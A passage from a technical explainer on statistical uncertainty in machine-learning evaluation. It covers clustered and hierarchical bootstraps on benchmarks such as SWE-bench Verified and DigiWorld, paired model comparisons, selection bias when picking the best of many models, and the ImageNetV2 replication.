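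Resampling sources instead of individual questions may widen the intervals only modestly. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) evaluates language models' research ideas through 1,200 pairwise comparisons from 200 research contexts, each with four proposals and so six pairs. Resampling contexts instead of pairs widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the most common ranking of the models, which appeared in all 10,000 resamples.

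For plain accuracy, Miller's formula does the same job without simulation. If s is the mark on an item, s̄ the mean of all n marks and c a cluster, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (s_{i,c} − s̄) )² ]

The analyst adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and sums the squares. The deviations add up to a large total when the marks in a cluster are all high or all low, and mostly cancel when the marks are unrelated.

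Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for evaluations with many questions, unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. This is sound advice for an average over many independent clusters, but not for small validation sets with near-perfect scores, where the normal approximation fails.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, derived a clustered standard-error formula for F1 and many other scores, so fewer cases require a bootstrap. For each cluster, the analyst counts the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and subtracts the counts that the overall proportions would predict for a cluster of that size. The variation in these differences across clusters gives the uncertainty of the four proportions. The slope of F1 with respect to each proportion then converts that uncertainty into a standard error for F1. The method allows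 any pattern of dependence within clusters, but it assumes that there are many clusters, that they are independent of each other and that none is large enough to dominate the data. It does not apply to scores of exactly 0 or 100%.

### Too few groups to resample

Both methods estimate how much sources vary from those in the validation set, so they work badly when the set has few sources. In the GSM-Symbolic evaluations with ten templates, each difficulty level had only three or four, and coverage was 85% even though the bootstrap resampled whole templates.

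Qiu found a more severe failure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Using the public results of 129 coding systems, Qiu drew evaluations of 40 tasks from only some of the repositories. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

With one repository, step 2 always draws that repository, so every resample contains the same 40 tasks and has the same accuracy. The interval is therefore a single point at any accuracy, whereas the ordinary bootstrap gives a single point only when all the marks are the same. Miller's formula also gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations within a single cluster add up to zero.

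With two repositories of 20 tasks each, a resample contains the first repository twice, the second twice, or each once. The percentile interval therefore runs from the lower repository score to the higher. It contains the true accuracy only if one repository scored above it and the other below. If each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, this happens half the time, close to the measured 53%. For R sources of equal size, the variance from a cluster bootstrap is on average (R − 1)/R of the true variance, which is half for two sources and 95% for twenty.

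The independent-items interval still had 83% coverage with one repository, even though it wrongly assumes that items are independent. Repositories differ much less than maths templates do, and the median ρ across the coding systems was 0.034. With very few groups and a small ρ, resampling whole groups can be worse than ignoring the grouping.

### Taking the missing variance from other data

Data from a single repository cannot show how much repositories differ. Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier evaluations, then multiply the width of the independent-items interval by √[1 + (V − 1)ρ].

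For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu used 15 of the 100 original questions behind the templates for the pilot and tested the intervals on the other 85. The wider intervals had 93% to 98% coverage in the designs with several variants per template. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated ρ from the results of ten randomly chosen coding systems and tested the intervals on the other 119 systems. Coverage was 94% to 95%, even with only one repository. Using results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten.

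Evaluators can also use the same data to plan, but they must account for the size of the pool. The measured standard deviation with ten templates was 3.52 times that with 100 templates, rather than the 2.77 times expected with an unlimited pool. The 100-template evaluations used a large share of the available templates without repeating any, so they overlapped and varied less than draws from an unlimited pool would. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the between-source variance by 1 − t/T when a sample contains t of the T available sources. With this correction, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49. The right factor for widening an interval is still 2.77, because the standard error that it multiplies also assumes an unlimited pool.

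A pilot can require more model calls than the evaluation itself. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for a 100-problem evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if many evaluations reuse its ρ. The pilot also needs enough original questions. With six instead of 15, the error in the predicted ratio ranged from −38% to +20%. A ρ estimated on one model may not apply to another, since ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the coding systems.

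The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. The pilot's estimates of ρ for this score varied from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions it included.

The pilot and evaluation also have to use different original questions. Qiu at first split the templates between the two within each difficulty level, but templates at different levels often came from the same question, so most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the evaluation data. The overlap did not affect ordinary accuracy, but it raised the coverage for pass@16 with ten templates from 76% to 80%.

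A good fit does not prove that shared sources cause the extra variance. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. When each evaluation took its problems from only 12 of the 35 groups, the design effect predicted that the standard deviation would increase 3.14-fold, and it increased 2.87-fold. Once every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary intervals had 99% coverage, which showed that the extra variance had come from the changing mix.

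Drawing few repositories can also cause bias. Qiu chose repositories with equal probability regardless of size, so tasks from small repositories appeared too often. This lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark. Resampling the 40 tasks, individually or in groups, cannot reveal this bias.

### Several attempts at one question

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so evaluators often run each question several times. The attempts form a group in the same way as variants of a template. Miller warns against computing a standard error from the pooled attempts as if each were a separate question. With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

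Var(Â) = [Var(x) + E(σ_i²)/K] / n

Here x is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, which varies between questions, and σ_i² is the variance between attempts at question i. More attempts per question reduce only the second term.

In Miller's example, x, the chance of answering a given question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With 100 questions and ten attempts at each, the true standard error is 3.2 points, but treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give 1.6. The analyst can avoid this mistake by averaging the attempts at each question and treating the 100 averages as the data. A cluster bootstrap that resamples whole questions also avoids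 it.

Whether more attempts or more questions would improve precision more depends on the benchmark. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their scores varied widely between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, scores varied less between questions and more between attempts. Extra attempts would therefore improve precision more on the logic task.

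### DigiWorld's nested levels

Some benchmarks have more than two levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro et al.) presents DigiWorld, which tests AI agents on 15 specially built Android apps. The apps contain 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario comes in many configurations, which differ in task details and in the app's stored data, visual theme and starting screen. An agent can attempt each configuration several times.

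The overall score is the average success rate within each app, averaged over the 15 apps with equal weight. To put an interval around it, D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples at several nested levels:

1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as the app has, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn scenario, draw with replacement from the task details, the stored data, the themes and the starting screens, separately for each. The combinations are the resampled configurations.
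3. Within each of these configurations, draw the attempts with replacement.
4. Compute the success rate for each app and average the 15 rates.
5. Repeat the whole cycle, 1,000 times for the published results, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The apps stay the same in every resample. The evaluation organisation METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap with other levels for its estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete.

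D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three attempts at each. They took the amount of variation from real DigiWorld results. The apps' success rates ranged from 16% to 62%. Within an app, the scenarios' true rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, and within a scenario, the configurations' rates had one of about 5 points. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 200 simulated experiments was as follows:

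| Levels resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

A rough calculation explains the low figure in the first row. Each experiment has 9,720 attempts, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. But there are only 120 scenarios, and the differences between them alone contribute 25/√120, or about 2.3 points. Resampling attempts keeps every scenario in place, so it misses nearly all of this variation.

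Intervals that are too narrow can lead to bad decisions. On three apps in the real results, Wald intervals showed a significant difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro but the hierarchical bootstrap did not. D'Oro and colleagues estimated the expected loss from choosing the worse model for an app, which is the probability of that mistake times the gap in success rates. Using the hierarchical intervals reduced the total expected loss over the apps from 9.8% to 6.0%.

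### Cluster or hierarchical bootstrap

With two levels, such as people and the texts they wrote, a cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all their texts, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples each person's texts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* compares the two in a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The chance that a model classifies a text correctly averages 90% across people, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes ρ about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

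With 30 texts per person, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the grouping covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The plain cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and with fewer than 20 people it stayed below 90%. Anglin also tested bootstrap versions that add an artificial person with one right and one wrong answer. With 20 people, coverage for these versions was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one.

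With about 3 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap with an artificial person had coverage close to 95%. The hierarchical version's coverage was consistently above 95%, and its intervals were wider than necessary. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster version when each person contributes only a few texts.

The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals are too wide because it counts some of the variation twice. A person's observed accuracy already depends on which texts were sampled, so resampling people captures that variation along with the real differences between people. Resampling the texts adds it again. With ρ at 0.11 and many people, this makes the standard error about 22% too large for 3 texts per person and 10% too large for 30, because a person's average depends less on which texts were sampled when there are more of them. With few people, the excess partly offsets the cluster bootstrap's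 usual underestimate of the standard error, which helps to explain the good result with 20 people.

The same double counting affects DigiWorld's method. In another simulation, with no real differences between scenarios or configurations, the full hierarchical bootstrap had 100% coverage. Its intervals were nearly five times as wide as those from resampling attempts alone, which had 86% coverage. Coverage was still 100% with modest differences of 8 points between scenarios and 3 between configurations. The 95% coverage in the main simulation therefore depends on the large differences between scenarios, and the method's intervals can be far too wide on a more uniform benchmark.

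For plain accuracy, an adjusted formula can replace both kinds of bootstrap. Anglin divides the number of texts by the design effect and uses the result as the sample size in a Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval. Because variation estimated from few people is uncertain, a second adjustment multiplies this sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding cut-off of the t distribution with degrees of freedom one less than the number of people. For 600 texts from 20 people, a design effect of 4.2 leaves about 142 effective texts, and the second adjustment reduces this to about 125. With both adjustments, the Agresti-Coull interval had 94.7% coverage for samples of this size.

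The formula also shows how to spend a labelling budget. For 400 texts, an accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, the interval extends 4.3 points to either side if 40 people contribute ten texts each, and 9.3 points if eight people contribute 50 each.

### Choosing the levels to resample

The levels an analyst resamples determine the population the interval applies to. If a level stays fixed, the interval applies only to the particular units at that level in the data, and it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling them. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) explains the choice with pupils in schools. If researchers picked schools at random and tested every pupil in them, they should resample schools. If the schools were fixed and the researchers picked pupils at random within them, they should resample only pupils. If they sampled both, they can resample both.

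The right interval also depends on the intended use. Anglin asks whether a text classifier will have to handle people outside the available data. If so, the interval has to include the variation between people. Otherwise, the classifier's success with these particular people's writing habits is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Similarly, the questions are fixed for NIST's benchmark accuracy but are a sample for its generalized accuracy.

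The choice of what to resample sometimes makes little difference. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much luck had inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified. Resampling all tasks as one pool gave an estimate of 1.12 points, keeping the mix of repositories roughly fixed gave 1.20, and resampling tasks from the same repository as a group gave 1.16. A repository that is hard for one model is probably hard for other models too, so it has little effect on which model ranks first.

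For DigiWorld, each additional level extends the interval to a wider population:

| Levels resampled | What the interval is about |
|---|---|
| Attempts | New attempts at the same configurations |
| Attempts and configurations | New configurations of the same scenarios |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | New scenarios in the same 15 apps |
| All of these and apps | New apps from the same population as the 15 |

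D'Oro and colleagues stop at the third row because they regard the apps as a curated set, not a random sample. Their interval therefore gives no information about how well an agent would do in a sixteenth app. If the 15 success rates in the simulation were spread evenly between 16% and 62%, treating the apps as a random sample would raise the standard error from about 2.3 points to nearly 4. Even the larger standard error would be valid for new apps only if the 15 were representative of them, and resampling cannot show whether they are.

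## Choosing the best of many models on one validation set

Each interval so far has described a single model that nobody chose for its score. Developers also use validation sets to choose between models, and then they need an interval for the difference between two scores or for the winning model's score.

### Two models, one set of items

Suppose model A answers 430 of 500 items correctly (86%) and model B answers 410 (82%). Their 95% intervals, 83.0% to 89.0% and 78.6% to 85.4%, overlap. If each model had answered its own sample of 500 items, the difference would have a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 8.5 points, so B might be just as good as A.

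Both models answered the same 500 items, however, and their marks mostly agree:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| A wrong | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The difference in accuracy depends only on the 40 items where one model is right and the other wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, there would be about 135 such items. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

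The paired bootstrap takes this into account by keeping the two marks for each item together:

1. Subtract B's mark from A's on every item, which gives 1, 0 or −1.
2. Draw 500 of these differences with replacement and average them.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take percentiles as usual.

If b items favour A and c favour B, the variance of the resampled difference is

[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

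With b = 30 and c = 10, the standard error is 1.25 points and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. It excludes zero, even though the separate intervals overlap. McNemar's test, which the *evalci* library also offers, uses the same 40 items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur with a probability of 0.2%.

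With more than two models, some gaps will look significant by chance. In a case study, *evalci* compares nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the library applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are no longer significant, although each has an uncorrected p-value of about 2% to 3%. The analysis had to treat the models' marks as unrelated because only their overall scores are public. A paired test on the marks for each question might have found some of these gaps significant.

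### The winner of twenty equal models

Now suppose that a developer tries 20 models on the 500 items and reports the best score. Every model has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 points. The scores are roughly normal, and the probability that all 20 lie less than z standard errors above 80% is Φ(z)^20, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the highest score, in standard errors above 80%, is therefore

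∫ z · 20 φ(z) Φ(z)^19 dz ≈ 1.87

where φ is the normal density. Since 1.87 × 1.79 is 3.3, the best score averages about 83.3%. The developer has gained nothing by choosing, because all the models are equally good, but the reported accuracy is 3.3 points too high.

The textbook interval lies entirely above 80% when a model has at least 417 right answers. A single model reaches 417 in 3.06% of samples. The probability that at least one of the 20 models does is 1 − (1 − 0.0306)^20, or 46%, so the nominal 95% interval around the winner misses the true accuracy almost half the time. The percentile interval misses it less often, about 40% of the time, because with 417 right answers its lower end usually falls exactly on 80%.

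Real models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the optimism from choosing the best one. If the right-or-wrong marks of any two models have correlation r, the models share part of their sampling error, and the shared part doesn't affect which model scores highest. The optimism is multiplied by √(1 − r). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For models of equal accuracy, this implies a correlation of (0.85 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.6.

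| Models compared | Average best score, independent errors | Interval entirely above 80% | Average best score, correlation 0.6 | Interval entirely above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 6% | 80.6% | 5% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 14% | 81.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 46% | 82.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 96% | 82.8% | 36% |

Real differences between the models also reduce the optimism in the winning score. If one of the 20 were truly 90% accurate, it would almost always win, and its score would contain hardly any optimism. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck added about 1.1 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 items.

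### Repeating the choice in every resample

Resampling only the winning model's results leaves out the selection step, so it cannot reveal the upward bias that selection adds to the winner's measured accuracy. To include that step, the analyst has to keep the results of all the models in a table, with 500 rows for the validation examples and 20 columns for the models, and resample whole rows.

Taking the best score in each resample does not by itself correct the optimism. In the example, the resampled best scores average about 84.7%, further from the truth than the original 83.3%, because resampling adds new luck to scores that already contain some. The bootstrap estimates the optimism as this rise of 1.4 points. Subtracting it from 83.3% gives about 82.0%, which removes only about two-fifths of the error.

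A better method scores each resample's winner on items that played no part in choosing it. Tsamardinos (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, introduced this as bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation:

1. Collect every model's predictions for every item, each made without training on that item.
2. Draw n rows of the table with replacement.
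3. Find the model with the best accuracy on the drawn rows.
4. Compute that model's accuracy on the rows left out of the draw, about 184 of the 500.
5. Repeat many times. The average is the corrected estimate, and the percentiles give an interval.

Luck on the drawn items does not carry over to the items left out, so the corrected estimate in the example averages 80%. When the models differ in true accuracy, the estimate tends to be slightly too low, because each resample contains only about 316 different items and the model chosen from them is somewhat worse on average than the one chosen from the full set.

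The method takes little compute because it trains no new models and only recomputes each candidate's average score in each resample, as *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) explains. Nested cross-validation, the usual alternative, repeats the whole search for the best model inside every training part. Tsamardinos found the bootstrap method faster and more accurate. However, it needs the marks of every model the developer considered, so it can't be used if the developer discarded the results of failed experiments.

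### Fresh items, or limits that hold for every candidate

The simplest fix is to score the winning model once on items that were not used to choose it. In the example, this score averages 80%, and an ordinary interval around it is valid again. This requires labeling another 500 items. If the developer instead splits the existing 500 in half, using one half to choose the model and the other to measure its accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points, and the choice is based on only 250 items.

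A test set is no longer fresh once someone acts on its result. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and, after each round, using that round's test set only for validation.

Simultaneous limits need no new items. Instead of making each model's interval valid on its own, the analyst makes them wide enough that all of them are likely to be right together. The winner's interval is then valid too, however the developer chose the winner. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error probability by the number of models m:

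P(at least one limit is wrong) ≤ m × (α/m) = α

With 20 models and α = 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows each limit to be wrong only 0.25% of the time. For a winning score of 83.3%, an ordinary one-sided lower limit is 1.645 standard errors below the score, at 80.6%. The Bonferroni limit is 2.81 standard errors below it, at 78.6%, and no longer excludes the true accuracy of 80%.

Bonferroni's limits are wider than necessary when the models make similar mistakes, because the errors in their scores are then correlated. The max-t method instead uses the distribution of the largest of these errors, which analysts rarely know but can estimate by resampling whole rows of the table. With a correlation of 0.6, the method reduces the factor from 2.81 to about 2.58, which raises the lower limit to 79.0%.

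*Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance* (Rink, 2025) combines this idea with bootstrap tilting. A tilted bootstrap gives wrong answers more weight in the resampling, which lowers the accuracy of the artificial population, until the observed score is only just plausible. That accuracy becomes the lower limit, after an adjustment for the number of models. Rink proved that coverage approaches the stated level as samples grow. In simulations with lasso and random forest classifiers, coverage was also reliable on finite samples, and the limits were about as tight as those of other methods.

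In the same simulations, neither bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation nor nested cross-validation always tracked the accuracy of the chosen model. For the bootstrap method, this is likely because different models can score best on different resamples. Its estimate is therefore an average over those models, and it describes the selection procedure rather than the one model the developer will use.

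Simultaneous limits also let a developer test several candidate models on the final test set and choose among them there. Taking only one model to that stage, as is usually advised, wastes information when several did about equally well in validation. Rink cites earlier work by Westphal and Brannath, who found that testing several candidates gives better final models, though the guaranteed accuracy is lower.

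### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The calculations above assume that the developer lists all the candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, people look at a score, change the model and try again, which can inflate the chosen model's validation accuracy much more.

If 100 models guess at random on 500 yes-or-no questions, the best one scores about 55.6% on average. A developer who sees all the scores can do better by reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote. After the reversals, each model is right about 51.8% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages to score about 64%. On new questions, the vote would still be right only half the time.

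Mania and colleagues give general rates for how the largest error in measured accuracy depends on the number of models, k, and the number of validation examples, n. The error is roughly proportional to √(log k/n) when the models are fixed in advance, but selectively combining them can raise it to the order of √(k/n). For 100 models, √(log k) is about 2.1 and √k is 10.

Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this situation. Their algorithm Thresholdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), stands between the developer and the validation items. For each model that the developer submits, it works as follows:

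1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the validation set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, report the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, report the validation accuracy with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the two accuracies agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the particular validation items, and the noise limits what the developer can learn from the other answers. In the worst case, mechanisms of this kind support quadratically more questions than exact scores do. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that such a mechanism can still handle only a limited number of "bad" hypotheses, roughly the square of the number of validation items. A large neural network often scores close to 100% on its training data, so nearly every submission would count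 toward this limit. The mechanism also protects the items only if nobody can see them some other way, so it can't protect the many benchmarks whose questions and answers are public.

### What happened in practice

In practice, the bias from choosing among many models has mostly been smaller than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the contest, and a private part that decides the winner. If competitors had adapted their models to the public items, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

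In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within two percentage points and were about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, and all five had obvious problems. One did not split its items at random, three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four competitions with the most submissions, the largest differences were about one percentage point.

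Part of this good result is due to large test sets. The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions, but it also had 249,344 public items, so the standard error was at most 0.1 points. Even the best of that many independent, equally good models would have gained only about 0.4 points by luck. A speech recognition contest is a harder test, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. Luck could have added as much as 3.6 points there, but the best submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

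The competitions showed some overfitting. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, though on such large test sets even tiny gaps are detectable. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to guard against overfitting, but caution that a firm recommendation needs broader study.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the effect in a controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training. For each of eight model designs on each of five image and language benchmarks, the researchers drew 30 random data splits and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters on each split, for a total of 36,000 models. They then compared the model that scored best on a separate validation set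 with the one that scored best on the test set.

Choosing on the test set inflated scores significantly on all five benchmarks, but the gain was often small compared with other sources of noise, such as the choice of split. Choosing on the test set and choosing on separate data often picked the same model. The ranking of the designs hardly changed as long as every design was tuned the same way, but it was still unfair to compare a design tuned on the test set with one tuned on other data. The settings were drawn at random, without regard to earlier scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about a developer who keeps adjusting a model in response to its scores.

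Choosing settings by their validation results can also mean discarding better ones. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40% of searches ended with settings that did worse on new data than settings tried earlier in the same search.

### Why theory and experience differ

Large test sets explain much of the gap. Mania and colleagues calculated that developers could score 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. With 500 items, the score of a single model whose true accuracy is 80% is off by more than a point over half the time.

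If we also account for the similarity between models, developers could safely score about four times as many of them on ImageNet. Mania and colleagues list other factors that probably help too. People often react only when a score beats the previous best, so most scores have no influence on later models. Having many possible answers also makes it harder to learn the answer key from scores, because reversing bad guesses works only for yes-or-no questions.

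The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he writes that developers ignored the rule about keeping test sets in a vault and put them on the internet. The field also long neglected benchmark methodology, and he thinks it got away with this "mostly by sheer luck". He considers rankings, not accuracies, the main scientific product of benchmarks. Accuracies change even between similar datasets, but the order of the models often stays the same. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, the order did not change.

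In the example of the 20 equal models, the developer's choice does no harm because every model's accuracy is 80%. The reported 83.3% is wrong, but it harms only people who rely on it. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo similarly distinguishes using a benchmark to find a direction for research from using it to certify that a system is ready.

Rankings can also be wrong because language models learn from web text, and some have seen more material resembling a given test than others. The better-prepared model may then rank higher without being better in general. A paired bootstrap cannot detect this, because the better-prepared model keeps its advantage in every resample. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends training all the models on the same task-specific data before comparing them. For the Kaggle competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suspected that distribution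 shift was a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets. The clearest failure there came from a split that was not random.

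## Rebuilding the test set: ImageNetV2 and DigiWorld

The Kaggle competitions split each test set at random, so the public and private parts came from one round of data collection. Comparing them cannot show how scores would change if somebody collected the data again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the same group had found losses of 4 to 10 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes.

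### Collecting ImageNet a second time

ImageNet's validation images show objects from 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", and come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues built the new set as follows:

1. They searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, and took photographs from the year or two after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on models trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates.
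2. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who picked the images that contained the named object. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who picked it is the image's selection frequency.
3. They put some original validation images into the same grids, so that the same workers judged old and new images.
4. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies had about the same distribution as those of the original images.
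5. They looked through the result, replaced wrong images and near-duplicates, and repeated this until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds.

They finalized the set of 10,000 images before running any models on it. They then scored 67 models, ranging from methods older than deep learning to the best networks of 2018.

### A drop far outside the interval

| Model | Original set (95% interval) | New set (95% interval) | Drop |
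|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% (82.5 to 83.2) | 72.2% (71.3 to 73.1) | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (77.9 to 78.7) | 67.0% (66.1 to 67.9) | 11.3 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (73.8 to 74.6) | 61.9% (60.9 to 62.8) | 12.3 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (56.1 to 57.0) | 44.0% (43.0 to 45.0) | 12.5 points |

These are Clopper-Pearson intervals, but with so many images a percentile bootstrap would give nearly the same results. For ResNet-152, the standard error on the original set is √(0.783 × 0.217/50,000), or 0.18 points, so the interval extends 0.36 points to either side. The drop in accuracy is 31 times that margin. If the new images had been another random sample from the same population, the two scores would have differed by less than 0.9 points in 95% of cases.

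Cross-validation did not predict the drop in accuracy either. Recht and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 images from the training data. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the label is among the model's five best guesses, was 92.5% on the original validation set, between 92.5% and 92.7% on the five held-out parts, and 84.7% on the new set. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains that such checks look too favourable because splitting data at random makes the parts resemble each other, whether or not future data will resemble them.

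The ranking of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on both sets, and the top model fell to third. A straight line describes the relation between the two accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A developer using the original set to choose between models would have chosen well, but the 78.3% accuracy measured on it was far from the accuracy on similar photographs, even though its confidence interval was less than one point wide.

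### Overuse or harder images

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: sampling error, optimism from repeated use of the old test set, and a difference between the two populations of images. Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop, which leaves the other two.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, as the slope of 1.11 shows. If years of tuning on the original validation images had inflated the scores, these models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Choosing among even hundreds of thousands of models fixed in advance would also raise the chosen model's score by only about one percentage point on a set of this size. This evidence does not rule out overuse that inflated every model's score by about the same amount. To test for that, Recht and colleagues would have needed a second random sample from the original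 collection that had been kept hidden, and they knew of none.

The evidence for harder images comes from two more test sets that the team drew from the same candidates. They differ only in the selection frequency an image needed to be included. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 71% when shown to the same workers.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
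|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three test sets, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. Accuracy varies by about as much across all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study.

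A simple model shows how harder images could lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill s answers an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy A over the whole set then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(A) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

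If the new set has a higher μ and the same σ, Φ⁻¹(A) falls by the same amount for every model. In the real results, it fell by 0.36 for PNASNet-large, 0.34 for ResNet-152, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for an older method whose accuracy dropped from 35.1% to 24.1%. Recht and colleagues offer this model of difficulty only as an illustration, but a single increase in μ nearly explains the drops across a wide range of accuracies.

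People may not notice the extra difficulty. In a small test on the hardest 5% of the old and new CIFAR-10 images, nine graduate students averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones. A neural network trained to tell the old images from the new was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The workers had picked the images in ImageNetV2 slightly more often than the original ones, so the new images should have been slightly easier, but models were less accurate on them. Recht and colleagues suspected that the cause was small differences in how people had annotated the two sets. The workers in 2018 were different from those in 2010 to 2012, and the ImageNet team had not published the exact thresholds for accepting an image.

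### Noise in the matching

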